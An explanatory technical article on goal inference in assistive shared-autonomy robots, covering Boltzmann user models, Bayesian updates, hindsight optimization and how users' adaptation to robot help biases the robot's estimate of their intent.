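# Inferring intent from user input that the robot's assistance has already shaped

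## How an assistive robot infers a person's goal from joystick commands

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and a robot's own actions jointly determine how the robot moves. One of the main uses is assistive robotics, where someone with a motor impairment steers a robot arm to pick up a glass or bring food to their mouth. Steering the arm unaided is tedious because joystick input is noisy and usually controls only some of the arm's possible movements at a time. To help, the robot must estimate what the person is reaching for, which it normally does from their commands.

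*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a typical case. A canteen, a block and a cup stand on a table in front of a robot arm. The person uses one joystick to move the hand horizontally, another to change its height, and a button to close it. Suppose the person wants the canteen, which stands on the left. The robot has a list of the three objects but no information about which one the person wants. The hand drifts forward before the person touches a joystick, because all three objects lie ahead. The person pushes forward and then left, and after each push the robot assigns more probability to the objects in that direction. Once the canteen is much more probable than the other objects, the robot also rotates the hand to grasp it, without a command from the person. The person sees the hand turn and takes that into account when giving the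 next command.

That is the whole loop: command, estimate, assistance, motion, next command. In Javdani's later version it runs fifty times a second.

### The user model

The arm's state x is its position and velocity, u is the person's command, and a is the assistance, which the robot adds to the command or substitutes for it. A transition function T(x′|x,u,a) gives the probability of each next state x′. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Each goal g has a cost that accumulates until the arm reaches it, and the cost-to-go is the part that remains. Q_g(x,u) is the negative of the cost-to-go for a person who gives command u in state x and then continues toward g, so a higher Q_g means a better command for that goal.

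To get from a command to a goal, the robot needs a user model: the probability of each command, given the state and the goal. The usual choice is

p(u|x,g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(x,u)).

This is the Boltzmann model, named after a distribution of the same shape in statistical physics. It describes a person who mostly gives good commands and sometimes poor ones, and whose serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The number β sets how rare mistakes are. At β = 0, every command is equally likely whatever the goal, so commands reveal nothing about it. As β grows, the probability of the best command approaches 1.

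Suppose the only possible goals are the canteen on the left and the cup on the right, and the person can push the joystick left, forward or right. Let β = 1, and let Q for the canteen be −1 for left, −2 for forward and −3 for right, with the values mirrored for the cup. A person who wants the canteen then pushes left with probability 0.67, forward with 0.24 and right with 0.09.

Javdani and colleagues derive the same form using maximum entropy inverse optimal control, a method for recovering a person's costs from their behaviour. The method assigns each whole sequence of states and commands a probability that falls exponentially as its total cost rises. The probability of a single command follows from that, with β absorbed into the units of cost. In principle the robot can learn the costs from demonstrations, but for the tabletop experiment the researchers wrote them by hand, using what they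 call "by no means the best cost function". The cost is constant far from a grasping position and falls linearly to zero close to it.

### Updating the goal belief

The goal belief b_t(g) is the robot's probability distribution over the possible goals after t commands. Bayes' rule updates it one command at a time, with the user model as the likelihood:

b_t(g) ∝ p(u_t|x_t,g) · b_{t−1}(g).

In words: multiply each goal's old probability by the probability of the new command under that goal, then rescale so that the results sum to one. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. For any two goals g and g′,

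log [b_t(g) / b_t(g′)] = log [b_{t−1}(g) / b_{t−1}(g′)] + log [p(u_t|x_t,g) / p(u_t|x_t,g′)].

The left side is the log-odds of g against g′. Each command adds one term to it, positive if the command fits g better and negative if it fits g′ better. Under the Boltzmann model that term is

β[Q_g(x_t,u_t) − Q_g′(x_t,u_t)] − [log Z_g(x_t) − log Z_g′(x_t)],

where Z_g(x) is the sum of exp(βQ_g(x,u)) over all commands. The Z terms matter. They stop a goal from gaining merely because it is cheap to reach from here; it gains only if the command was good for it compared with the other commands the person could have given.

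In the example, a push to the left adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of the canteen against the cup. Starting from even odds, one push raises the probability of the canteen to 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent if the Q-values stay the same. A push forward adds nothing. The robot adds these terms without tracking why any of them was large, and it treats each command as independent of the earlier ones given the state and the goal. A small error in the likelihood that consistently favours the same goal therefore accumulates just as real evidence does.

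Some earlier predictors inferred the goal only by comparing where the arm started with where it is now. This works as long as the person alone moves the arm. Once the robot helps, the arm drifts toward whichever object is already rated the most likely goal, and a predictor based on positions treats that drift as evidence of the person's intent. Javdani and colleagues identified this as positive feedback and blocked it by scoring only the commands, so that the probability of a sequence under g is the product of the terms p(u_t|x_t,g). The robot's own motion then never counts directly as evidence, though it can still affect the prediction indirectly if it changes the person's commands.

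### Arbitration

Arbitration is the rule that combines command and assistance into the executed motion. The most common rule is linear blending. If w is the command the robot would give on its own, the arm executes

(1 − α)u + αw,

where α runs from 0 (the person alone) to 1 (the robot alone). Written as an addition to the person's command, the assistance is a = α(w − u). Some systems fix α in advance. Others raise it as confidence in the inferred goal grows, as Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*.

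Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) generalized this scheme in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*. Their user study indicated that the right amount of help depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. They listed "the closed loop between prediction and user behavior" among the remaining challenges.

Help comes late when assistance is blended by confidence. Javdani's 2017 thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, reports an experiment in which people steered a fork toward one of several bites of food on a plate. A method that helped only after its confidence in one bite reached a threshold gave no help for 69 per cent of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that threshold. By then users had generally finished the hardest part, turning the fork, which required switching back and forth between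 control modes.

### Hindsight optimization

The alternative that Javdani and colleagues propose never picks a single goal. They set the problem up as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the robot knows where the arm is, the goal is the hidden part, and the person's commands are the observations. An exact solution would have to weigh every future command and every belief those commands could lead to, and that is out of reach for a robot that must react at once. Hindsight optimization replaces it with a weighted sum. Let J_g(x,u,a) be the cost-to-go of assistance a if the goal were g and the robot knew it. The robot chooses the a that minimizes

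Σ_g b(g) J_g(x,u,a).

The robot weights each goal by its probability when choosing how to move. If the hand is exactly between two equally probable objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot adds nothing. Its help grows as one object becomes more probable, which looks like blending. But if the hand is further back, moving forward brings it closer to both objects, so the robot moves forward at once, with no confidence in either. That is why the hand in the tabletop scene drifted forward before the person had done anything, and why the robot in the feeding experiment turned the fork and brought it near all the bites while the goal was still uncertain. Trials with this method lasted 18.5 seconds on average, less time than the other method needed to start helping.

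Two additions make this approach usable. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the person's command, since people tend to want to stay in charge. The robot also computes J_g as though the person were about to release the joystick and leave the robot to finish alone, which is much easier than predicting the person's commands all the way to the goal.

The sum assumes that the goal will become known right after the present step. Under that assumption, trying to find out the goal is pointless, so the robot never acts to gather information. For example, it will not hold still at a fork in the path to see which way the person pushes. Javdani and colleagues think this suits the setting. People give commands all the time, so the robot gets information without seeking it, and a robot that kept testing its user would probably be frustrating.

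Ten people with robotics experience tried hindsight optimization and confidence-based blending on the tabletop task. They grasped objects faster (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimization. They tended to prefer blending, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A system that assists only once its estimate of the person's goal is confident enough collects its early evidence while the person is steering alone. Hindsight optimization assists from the start, so nearly every command it uses to infer the goal comes from a person who is already getting help.

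### The stationarity assumption

The user model p(u|x,g) does not depend on the robot's action a. It therefore makes the stationarity assumption that people give the same commands with assistance as without it. Javdani and colleagues state this at the outset by assuming that the user follows a policy for a known goal "without knowledge of assistance".

Formally the assumption enters through Q_g. To work out the cost-to-go of a command, one needs a forecast of what the arm will do next, and the user model takes that forecast from a person who does not model the robot's actions at all. In place of T(x′|x,u,a), the person's dynamics are

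T(x′|x,u,0).

The 2015 paper expresses this as x′ = T(x, D(u)), where D(u) is the motion the command u would produce without assistance. A user model built this way is a fixed user model.

The fixed model does account for the robot's past movements, because the person sees x and x reflects all of them. If the assistance carries the hand past the cup, the model predicts that the person will steer from the new position. But it does not account for commands that depend on what the robot is doing or is about to do. A person may let go because the hand is already heading the right way, or push harder to overrule the robot. Under the fixed model, both responses can be explained only by the goal or as noise.

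The user model leaves out the robot's assistance to keep the computation tractable. With T(x′|x,u,0), the robot can compute Q_g from the arm and the goal alone. If the model included the assistance, the definitions would be circular, because the command depends on the help the person expects, the help depends on the robot's belief about the goal, and that belief depends on how the robot interprets the command. Javdani's thesis gives a computational reason for a related shortcut, in which the robot plans as though it will finish alone. Simulating the user's and robot's policies together while choosing an action is too slow to do in full.

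The 2015 paper acknowledges in its conclusion that its model ignores how users adapt to the robot's help, although some of its own participants changed their strategy once the robot was assisting them. It suggests that extending the model to a stochastic game might remove this limitation from both prediction and assistance. In a stochastic game, two players act over many steps, and each player's best policy depends on the other's.

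### The same update in 2026

Systems published in 2026 still use the fixed model. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) multiply a prior over goals by one likelihood per command, each proportional to exp(−β · cost). The cost combines the angle between the command and the direct line to the goal (weight 0.7) with how far the strength of the push is from the ideal (weight 0.3). They calibrated β to 10 on 1,968 recorded cursor movements. With angles in radians, a single command that points 30 degrees closer to one goal than to another shifts the log-odds toward the first goal by about 3.7, before smoothing.

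The training method is new. A neural network sets α from the full goal belief, and the network and the inference module are trained together to improve task performance. This training might account for some average effect of the assistance. But the likelihood depends only on the command, position and goal, so it does not distinguish a strongly assisted command from an unassisted one. The system's test with people used a cursor, and its robot-arm tasks ran in simulation.

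In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a real arm, an Xbox controller and a haptic device. Their likelihood for each goal grows exponentially with the similarity between the person's commands and the actions that a policy trained for that goal would take. They measure this similarity over the last six commands and in the current direction. The likelihood has no term for assistance either. This is more of a problem here because the system also gives a second kind of help, which is meant to influence the person: the arm responds readily to pushes that agree with the inferred goal and sluggishly to those that don't. The twelve participants rated this version above ordinary shared autonomy on items that included "I adjusted my operation based on the robot's cues."

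*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which uses the operator's gaze and a motion signal to update its estimate of which of six objects the operator wants. The abstract describes the motion signal as the motion of the robot arm, but the method section describes it as the operator's directional input. If it is the operator's input, this system also uses a fixed user model. If it is the arm's motion, the robot's own help counts directly as evidence of what the operator wants, which is the feedback that Javdani and colleagues deliberately blocked in 2015.

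## How people change their commands when the robot helps

The stationarity assumption is a claim about human behaviour, so experiments can test it. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) reports two experiments that did. In both, the robot inferred goals with a fixed Boltzmann user model. It then averaged the best movements toward each goal, weighted by its belief in each goal, and blended the result with the person's command. The user weight is the person's share of the blend, 1 − α in the blending rule.

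### The bubble-popping game

Twenty-four people, 21 of them students, used the arrow keys to move a spiked ball around a computer screen and pop drifting bubbles. The ball could cross the window in under a second, so it was hard to control and assistance was useful. Each person played three one-minute games, in an order that varied between people. At a user weight of 1, the ball followed the key commands exactly. At 0.5, it followed the average of the command and the assistance. At 0, which Aronson and Short call guided autonomy, the keys affected only the goal belief and the robot controlled all the movement.

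People popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance (F(2,69) = 218.6, with p < 10⁻¹² for every pair of conditions). They also pressed keys for a smaller share of the time under guided autonomy than in either of the other conditions.

After each game, the players described their strategy in their own words, and two raters assigned each answer to one or more of seven themes.

| What players described (number out of 24) | User weight 1 | User weight 0.5 | User weight 0 |
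|---|---|---|---|
| Steering actively | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Using a particular trick | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Aiming only roughly | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Heading for groups of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Giving hardly any input | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Going along with the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |

With full control, players described their own tricks, such as moving along diagonals or lining up several bubbles. At a weight of 0.5, they aimed more coarsely, sending the ball toward a group of bubbles and leaving the fine movements to the robot. One said they "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". Under guided autonomy, many gave up aiming. One player started with the strategy from the previous game and ended up mashing the keys. Another let the robot play alone and stepped in only when the ball was far from every bubble.

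Aronson and Short then checked whether the key presses matched these accounts. For each game, they added up how far the commanded direction turned, counting each start or stop as 45 degrees. Players who keep correcting the ball's course get a larger total than players who hold down a single key. The totals differed between conditions (F(2,46) = 19.44, p < 10⁻⁶) and in every pairwise comparison, and the differences were consistent with the strategies that players had reported. The analysis was exploratory because they based its design on the players' answers.

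The key presses alone would not refute the stationarity assumption, because it concerns the commands people give in the same state, and assistance changes which states come up. If assistance stops the ball from overshooting, even a player who ignored it would need to make fewer reversals. The written answers are stronger evidence, because someone who presses keys at random, or hardly presses any, is no longer choosing commands by where the bubbles are.

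### Picking up a cup against the assistance

For the second study, Aronson and Short put a robot arm on a table in a public walkway for a day and invited passers-by to use it. They kept the data from 30 people. The task was to lower the gripper onto one of two cups of candy, and anyone who succeeded kept the candy. Participants steered the arm horizontally, then pressed a button to start a steady descent, during which they could keep steering.

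The robot's goals were three arbitrary points that formed a triangle around the two cups. Neither cup was a goal, so the assistance pulled the arm toward places where there was nothing to pick up.

Everyone did two sets of four trials, with no practice beforehand. In the first set, at a user weight of 0.5, people picked up a cup in 42 of 120 trials (35 per cent), and a successful trial took 29.9 seconds on average. Seven of the 30 never succeeded in this set. Aronson and Short then adjusted the difficulty of the second set to each person's results:

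| Successes in first set | People | User weight in second set | Arm speed in second set | Successes in second set | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.8 | half | 61 of 64 | 10.6 s |
| 2 | 9 | 0.5 | unchanged | 16 of 36 | 14.9 s |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 times | 10 of 20 | 26.4 s |

All 30 people succeeded at least once over the two sets. The weakest 16 had succeeded in only 9 of 64 trials before the change. Their robot arm became slower at the same time as the misdirected assistance became weaker, so we can't separate the two effects using these figures.

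Aronson and Short measured learning by comparing the first two trials of each set with the last two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later trials, thirteen had the same number and four had one fewer. The average gain was 0.3 successes (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56). The nine people who repeated the original difficulty did not improve from one set to the next, with 18 successes in 36 trials in the first set and 16 in the second. But the triangle of false goals was upside down in the second set, so what they had learned about the direction of the pull may no longer have applied.

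Several participants found points where the arm would stay almost still. They brought the gripper to such a point above a cup, started the descent and made only small corrections on the way down. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) later showed mathematically that these points, which nobody had designed, result from how the assistance responds to commands. Other participants began by moving the arm around just to see how it responded, so their first commands were not aimed at any cup.

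### Five reactions and what they do to the evidence

A command is evidence about a person's goal only to the extent that the person would have given a different command for a different goal. Different reactions to assistance affect the strength of this evidence differently.

Some people give less input when the robot helps, which leaves it fewer commands to learn from. Javdani and colleagues saw this in their 2015 tabletop experiment, where some of the people who preferred hindsight optimization gave only enough input to guide the arm to the right object. With that method, one of them never gave input along one of the three axes, because the assistance was already moving the arm that way, toward all the objects. Such a person may be giving no input because the robot has guessed correctly, but the lack of input does not confirm the guess. In the example that Javdani and colleagues illustrate,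 the goal probabilities do not change while the person gives no input.

How much people leave to the robot depends on whether they can foresee what it will do. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) compared different displays of the robot's plan. Without a display, people gave no commands for 33 per cent of the trajectory. Showing only the predicted goal raised this to 39 per cent, which was not a significant change, but showing the goal and the planned path raised it to 58 per cent. A robot that shows its plan clearly may therefore receive less evidence about what its user wants.

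Coarse pointing still gives some evidence of what the person wants. A push toward a cluster of bubbles rules out the bubbles on the other side of the screen, but the player would have given the same push for any bubble in the cluster. This ambiguity doesn't matter in the game, because every bubble is worth ten points. But someone who wanted one of two cups standing side by side, and pointed just as coarsely, would be leaving the choice to the robot.

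When people oppose the assistance, their commands are informative, but partly about the assistance itself. If the robot is pulling the hand to the left, a person who wants to go straight ahead has to push forward and to the right, so the push does not point toward the goal. Opposition also does not always mean that the robot has the wrong goal. Javdani and colleagues plotted the commands of one person who preferred blending. These commands sometimes opposed even the help that the robot would have given had it known the goal, which suggests that the person wanted to reach the object by a different route. The person still finished faster with this assistance than with blending.

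Complaints of this kind are common in recent systems. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a study with 12 users, people said that one comparison method resisted their inputs and another interrupted them with wrong guesses. In *AssistDLO* (2026), which covers remote handling of flexible objects, users reported more "fighting" with linear blending than with another form of assistance. Experts also reported more effort with blending than in a mode that left their commands unchanged. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) proposes that steadier goal inference makes operators resist less but slows the response when they change their minds. None of these ratings, remarks and conjectures measures how often or how hard people push against the robot.

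Probing commands carry no information about the goal, because the person would give them whatever the goal was. A fixed user model still treats them as evidence for whichever goal lies in that direction. Aronson and Short warn that mistaking such movements for goal-directed ones can make some assistance systems fail completely. They cite *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), in which Aronson and Admoni found that predicting goals from joystick input works especially well when people's behaviour fits the standard noisy-but-sensible models.

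Random pressing is as uninformative as probing and may last longer. People have a reason to stop probing once they understand how the robot responds, but the players who pressed keys at random had no reason to stop because the bubbles kept popping anyway.

### How far the two studies count against stationarity

Aronson and Short treat success in the cup study as evidence of adaptation in itself, arguing that someone who drove the arm as if it were unassisted would be carried away from the cups. This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because a person who pushes toward the cup from wherever the hand is will also correct for much of the drift, without thinking about the assistance. A fixed user model describes exactly this behavior. The study had no group that used the arm without assistance, and no simulated user who failed to adapt, to show how many cups a person would pick up without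 adapting.

This explanation fits the results at the hardest level less well. The assistance there had four times the weight of the person's command, so the five participants could not simply overpower it, yet they still succeeded in half their trials. However, these five were the most successful of the thirty participants.

The improvement with experience has a similar weakness. Participants had never practised with the arm, and beginners would probably also improve without assistance. Aronson and Short correctly reason that success can rise only if people change how they control the arm, but that change need not be a response to the assistance. The evidence that people adapted to the assistance itself comes from participants' descriptions of what they did, especially their use of stable points that exist only because of the assistance.

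Both tasks were kept simple so that people could work out how the assistance behaved within minutes. Aronson and Short acknowledge that people may not adapt in the same way to more complex tasks. Most participants were students, many of them in technical subjects, and in the cup study they had often watched others use the arm before their turn.

Neither study measured how accurately the robot inferred people's goals. In the bubble game, nobody recorded which bubble a player wanted, and a player heading for a cluster may not have wanted any particular one. In the cup study, the robot could not have inferred the right goal, because the cups were not on its list of possible goals. The two studies therefore give good reason to think people's commands change with assistance, but they do not show how many wrong inferences result.

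The high scores in the bubble game show that assistance can improve performance even when the stationarity assumption is false. Aronson and Short suggest that adaptation may even add to the benefit, because people learn to leave the robot the parts of the task that it does well. But the scores don't show that the inference worked. The robot earns as many points for going to the wrong bubble as to the right one, which is why players did best in the condition where many of them had stopped aiming.

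An existing dataset could help fill the gap. For *HARMONIC*, Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018) recorded 24 people steering a fork to one of three marshmallows, in 480 trials with the robot's share of control at 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The files contain the joystick input and the probability the robot assigned to each marshmallow over the course of the trial. Researchers could compare those probabilities with the marshmallow the fork reached, separately for each level of assistance. The comparison would be most reliable when the robot's share was low. At a share of 1, the robot's guess decided where the fork went, so the end point is poor evidence of what the person wanted.

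### Smaller differences in assistance and longer use

No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but newer experiments address parts of the question, such as whether people notice assistance that varies less than it did in the bubble game. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people grasped a can twice and judged which attempt had involved more help. More of them were right than wrong when the robot's share differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1 most thought the two were equal. They also felt less in control as the robot's share rose. There was only one goal, which the robot was given, so the experiment did not test inference. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so nobody could rest and let it finish.

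Practice may change which reactions are common. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a study of assisted navigation, participants found one method too aggressive and could not anticipate its actions, but said they might have preferred it with more practice. One of Javdani and colleagues' participants disliked hindsight optimization at first, then began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Someone who opposes the assistance in the first session might rest and let it act by the tenth, but experiments that last 10 or 15 minutes are too short to show that change.

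Assistance can also affect how people drive after it is removed. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 60 people practise simulated racing or parallel parking. Some practised with ordinary blending at a robot share of 0.8, some alone, and some with a method that guides learners to situations where they have most to learn. Everyone drove unassisted before and after. On the racetrack, the learning method improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as blending did. Practising alone improved them even more, but with many more collisions. This complicates the stationarity assumption. If practising with a robot changes how someone drives without it, a user model fitted to their unassisted driving on the first day may not fit even their unassisted driving a month later. The study lasted only one session of about an hour, and Srivastava and colleagues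 call for longer studies.

In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, in which a person with quadriplegia controlled a mobile robot at home for twelve days. The user wore sleeves that pick up the faint muscle signals remaining in paralysed forearms. To have the robot line itself up with an object, the user named the object aloud, so the robot did not have to infer the target from commands that its help had influenced.

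## How the robot's help distorts its estimate of the goal

A robot that infers the target from a person's commands can make two errors once it starts helping. It can treat its own movement as evidence of what the person wants. It can also use only the commands but misread them by assuming that people steer the same way with help as without it. Both errors involve the feedback loop between command and assistance, but correcting one does not correct the other.

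### Counting the robot's own motion as evidence

The first error comes from a shortcut. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, started from a method for predicting where a pedestrian is heading, which assumes that the pedestrian roughly minimizes some cost. The full calculation is feasible for someone walking across a floor but not for an arm with many joints. If a quadratic function approximates the cost well, however, three path costs are enough. Let S be the starting position and x the current one. C(S→x) is the cost of the path so far, and C\*(x→g) is the cost of the cheapest path from x to goal g. The score of a goal is

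p(g) · exp[C\*(S→g) − C(S→x) − C\*(x→g)].

The exponent is zero if the arm is on the cheapest path to g, and it becomes more negative as the path turns into a detour. The path so far costs the same whatever the goal, so it drops out when we compare two goals. Apart from the prior, the log-odds of B against A are

[C\*(S→B) − C\*(x→B)] − [C\*(S→A) − C\*(x→A)].

Each bracket measures progress, meaning how much easier the goal has become to reach since the start. The formula has no term for who made the progress, which is fine for pedestrians because they move themselves.

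In a simple example, object A is far to the left of a robot arm, object B is far to the right, and cost equals distance. The person does not touch the joystick, and at each step the robot drifts one unit closer to B and one unit further from A. The log-odds of B therefore rise by 2 per step, which multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. If the odds start even, the probability of B is 88 per cent after one step, 98 per cent after two and 99.8 per cent after three.

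The drift usually depends on the goal belief, which closes the loop. Suppose the robot moves by the average of its best movements toward each goal, weighted by the probability of the goal. Chen and colleagues compute the robot's command this way, although they score goals by commands and so avoid this particular error. With two goals in opposite directions, the robot's speed toward B is b(B) − b(A). If L is the log-odds of B, that difference equals tanh(L/2), and each step changes L to

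L + 2 tanh(L/2),

which is close to 2L when L is small. At exactly even odds the robot stays still. But the slightest lead for either goal roughly doubles at each step. A robot that starts with 51 per cent for B reaches 98 per cent in seven steps without a single command.

This is the positive feedback that Javdani and colleagues warned about, and the person may not be able to stop it by pushing back. Suppose the robot is already nearly certain that the goal is B, its command has a weight of 0.8 in a linear blend with the person's, and the person pushes the joystick fully left, toward A. The arm still moves 0.6 units toward B per step, so the robot's estimated odds of B more than triple with each step.

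*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mistake in a more general setting and calls it self-delusion. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. But if the model chooses a box at random and then updates on that choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, although the correct probability is still one half. The expert's choice was evidence because the expert knew where the prize was. In shared autonomy, the person corresponds to the expert, and the robot's drift toward B corresponds to the model's random choice.

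An assistant can make this mistake even when it has done nothing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) considers an assistant that infers a person's goal from a joint plan for both of them. If the assistant treats its own inactivity so far as part of that plan, it may conclude that the person has a goal that requires no help.

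### What scoring only the commands changes

Javdani and colleagues' remedy was to multiply the probabilities of the commands and leave the path out. The maximum-entropy version of their user model shows exactly what this removes. There the log-probability of a command is

log p(u|x,g) = −C_g(x,u) + log Z_g(x′) − log Z_g(x),

where C_g(x,u) is the cost of one step, and x′ is the state that the command would produce without assistance. The quantity −log Z_g(x) acts as the cost-to-go from x, so the last two terms together are the progress the command would make by itself.

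If the person alone moves the arm, x′ is also the next state in the record. When the log-probabilities are added up, the intermediate Z terms then cancel in pairs, leaving the exponent of Dragan and Srinivasa's shortcut, with these softened costs-to-go in place of the minimum-cost paths. Without assistance, scoring the path is therefore nearly the same as scoring the commands. Once the robot adds its own motion, the next state differs from x′. The shortcut then uses the whole movement to score the goal, while the command score uses only the part that the command would have produced.

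The robot's motion still has an effect, because each command is scored at the state the robot helped to reach. The clearest case is silence. With u = 0, nothing moves the arm in the unassisted forecast, so x′ = x and the two Z terms cancel:

log p(0|x,g) = −C_g(x,0).

The log-probability of giving no command is therefore minus the cost of staying at the current state for one step. In Javdani and colleagues' tabletop experiment, this cost is the same for every object while the hand is far from all of them, so giving no command doesn't favor any object. When the hand is near one object, the cost for that object is lower, so giving no command makes that object more probable. If the cost is 1 for a distant canteen and 0.5 for the cup beside the hand, each step without a command adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the cup over the canteen. Ten such steps multiply the odds by about 148.

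This is reasonable if the person steered the hand to the cup and then let go. If the robot moved the hand there, the person might be satisfied or might be waiting to see what happens next. The score is the same in all these cases, so a robot that drifts toward the cup because the cup is the slightly more probable goal can still gain confidence when the person gives no input once the hand arrives. The gain starts later than under the shortcut and depends on how the cost varies near the object.

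### Why feedback alone does no harm

It might seem that a robot whose help influences the commands can never interpret them correctly. Bayes' rule gives a different answer. Let h_t be the history before command u_t: every earlier state, command and assistance, together with the current state. Each step of the record has three parts:

1. The person gives command u_t with probability p(u_t|h_t,g).
2. The robot chooses assistance a_t with probability π(a_t|h_t,u_t).
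3. The arm moves to the next state with probability T(x_{t+1}|x_t,u_t,a_t).

The probability of the whole record, given a goal, is

p(record|g) = p(x_0) ∏_t p(u_t|h_t,g) · π(a_t|h_t,u_t) · T(x_{t+1}|x_t,u_t,a_t).

The goal appears only in the probability of the commands. The robot does not know the goal, so its choice depends on the goal only through what it has already seen. The motors and joints respond in the same way whatever the person wants. In Bayes' rule, every factor that is the same for all goals cancels:

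p(g|record) ∝ p(g) ∏_t p(u_t|h_t,g).

*A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) uses a similar factorization for a single agent, with one term for how states follow from actions and another for how actions follow from states. The derivation here also separates the person's actions from the robot's.

The cancellation makes sense because the robot moves toward B in response to earlier commands, which the belief already includes. Counting the movement as well would count those commands twice. Ortega and colleagues reach the same result by treating an agent's own action as an intervention, meaning that the agent set its value from outside the process it is trying to learn about. The probability of the action then disappears from the update, and only the action's consequences can provide information. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative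 Language-Guided Inverse Planning* adds that it is also enough for the assistant to recognize that its actions come from a different policy than the one it attributes to the person's joint plan.

The derivation holds only if the record includes everything the robot uses to infer the goal. If a camera tracks the person's gaze and the robot acts on it, the gaze needs its own likelihood, because otherwise the robot's movements would carry information that the record lacks. The starting position must also be independent of the goal, or its probability has to stay in the formula. For example, a person who parks a wheelchair next to the cup before switching on the arm has already given some evidence that the cup is the goal.

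But the derivation doesn't require people to ignore the assistance. They may rest, anticipate the robot or fight it, and the robot may change its behaviour every time its belief changes. The goal belief is still correct as long as p(u_t|h_t,g) is correct.

One consequence is easy to check. Suppose the person wants B. Each command multiplies the odds of A against B by p(u|h,A)/p(u|h,B). The average of this factor, weighted by how often someone who wants B gives each command, is

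Σ_u p(u|h,B) · p(u|h,A)/p(u|h,B) = Σ_u p(u|h,A) = 1,

provided that every command has some chance of occurring under B. A robot with the right likelihood can be misled by an unlucky run of commands, but nothing it does with the arm can make the odds of the wrong goal grow on average.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same dependence explicit for assistance games, where a person and a robot pursue an objective that only the person knows. The person's action may depend on what the robot currently believes about the objective. How an action changes that belief depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal.

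### Leaving the robot out of the likelihood

A fixed user model uses p(u_t|x_t,g) where the derivation requires p(u_t|h_t,g). The two are equal if people respond only to the arm's state, which is the stationarity assumption. In that case, Javdani and colleagues' method is exactly right, however much the robot helps. If people respond to what the robot is doing, the fixed model gives some commands the wrong weight, or even the wrong sign, as evidence about the goal.

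In *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa noted that most methods, including their own earlier work, have this problem because they learn to predict commands from people steering without help and then apply the predictions while the robot is helping. They instead wrote the user's policy as p(u_t|ξ_t), where ξ_t is the history of states, commands and robot actions.

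An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. A is on the left and B on the right, and at each step the person can push right, do nothing or push left. The fixed model has the right probabilities for unassisted steering. But the robot is now moving fast toward B, and people behave differently:

| Command | Fixed model, person wants B | Fixed model, person wants A | Actual behaviour, person wants B | Actual behaviour, person wants A |
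|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

Someone who wants B has little reason to push right, because the arm is going there anyway. They mostly leave the joystick alone, and sometimes pull left to slow the arm down. Someone who wants A has to act, and almost always pushes left. People in experiments have shown or described both resting and opposing the arm, but nobody has measured these frequencies.

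Suppose the robot observes the commands none, none, left, none, and starts from even odds:

| Command | Odds with the fixed model | Odds with the correct likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | even | 6 to 1 for B |
| None | even | 36 to 1 for B |
| Left | 7 to 1 for A | 12.7 to 1 for B |
| None | 7 to 1 for A | 76 to 1 for B |

The fixed model ends at 87.5 per cent for A, while the correct likelihood gives 98.7 per cent for B. Both use the same four commands, and neither uses the robot's motion as evidence. Different starting odds would multiply both final odds by the same factor, so a robot that started at 3 to 1 for B would end at 7 to 3 for A with the fixed model and about 229 to 1 for B with the correct likelihood.

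Most of the difference comes from the moments when the person gives no input. The fixed model treats these as neutral, because people steering alone do nothing equally often for both goals. But while the robot is rushing toward B, each such moment is six times as likely with someone who wants B as with someone who wants A. The push to the left favours A by a factor of only 2.8, because people who want B also push left to slow the robot. The fixed model puts that factor at 7.

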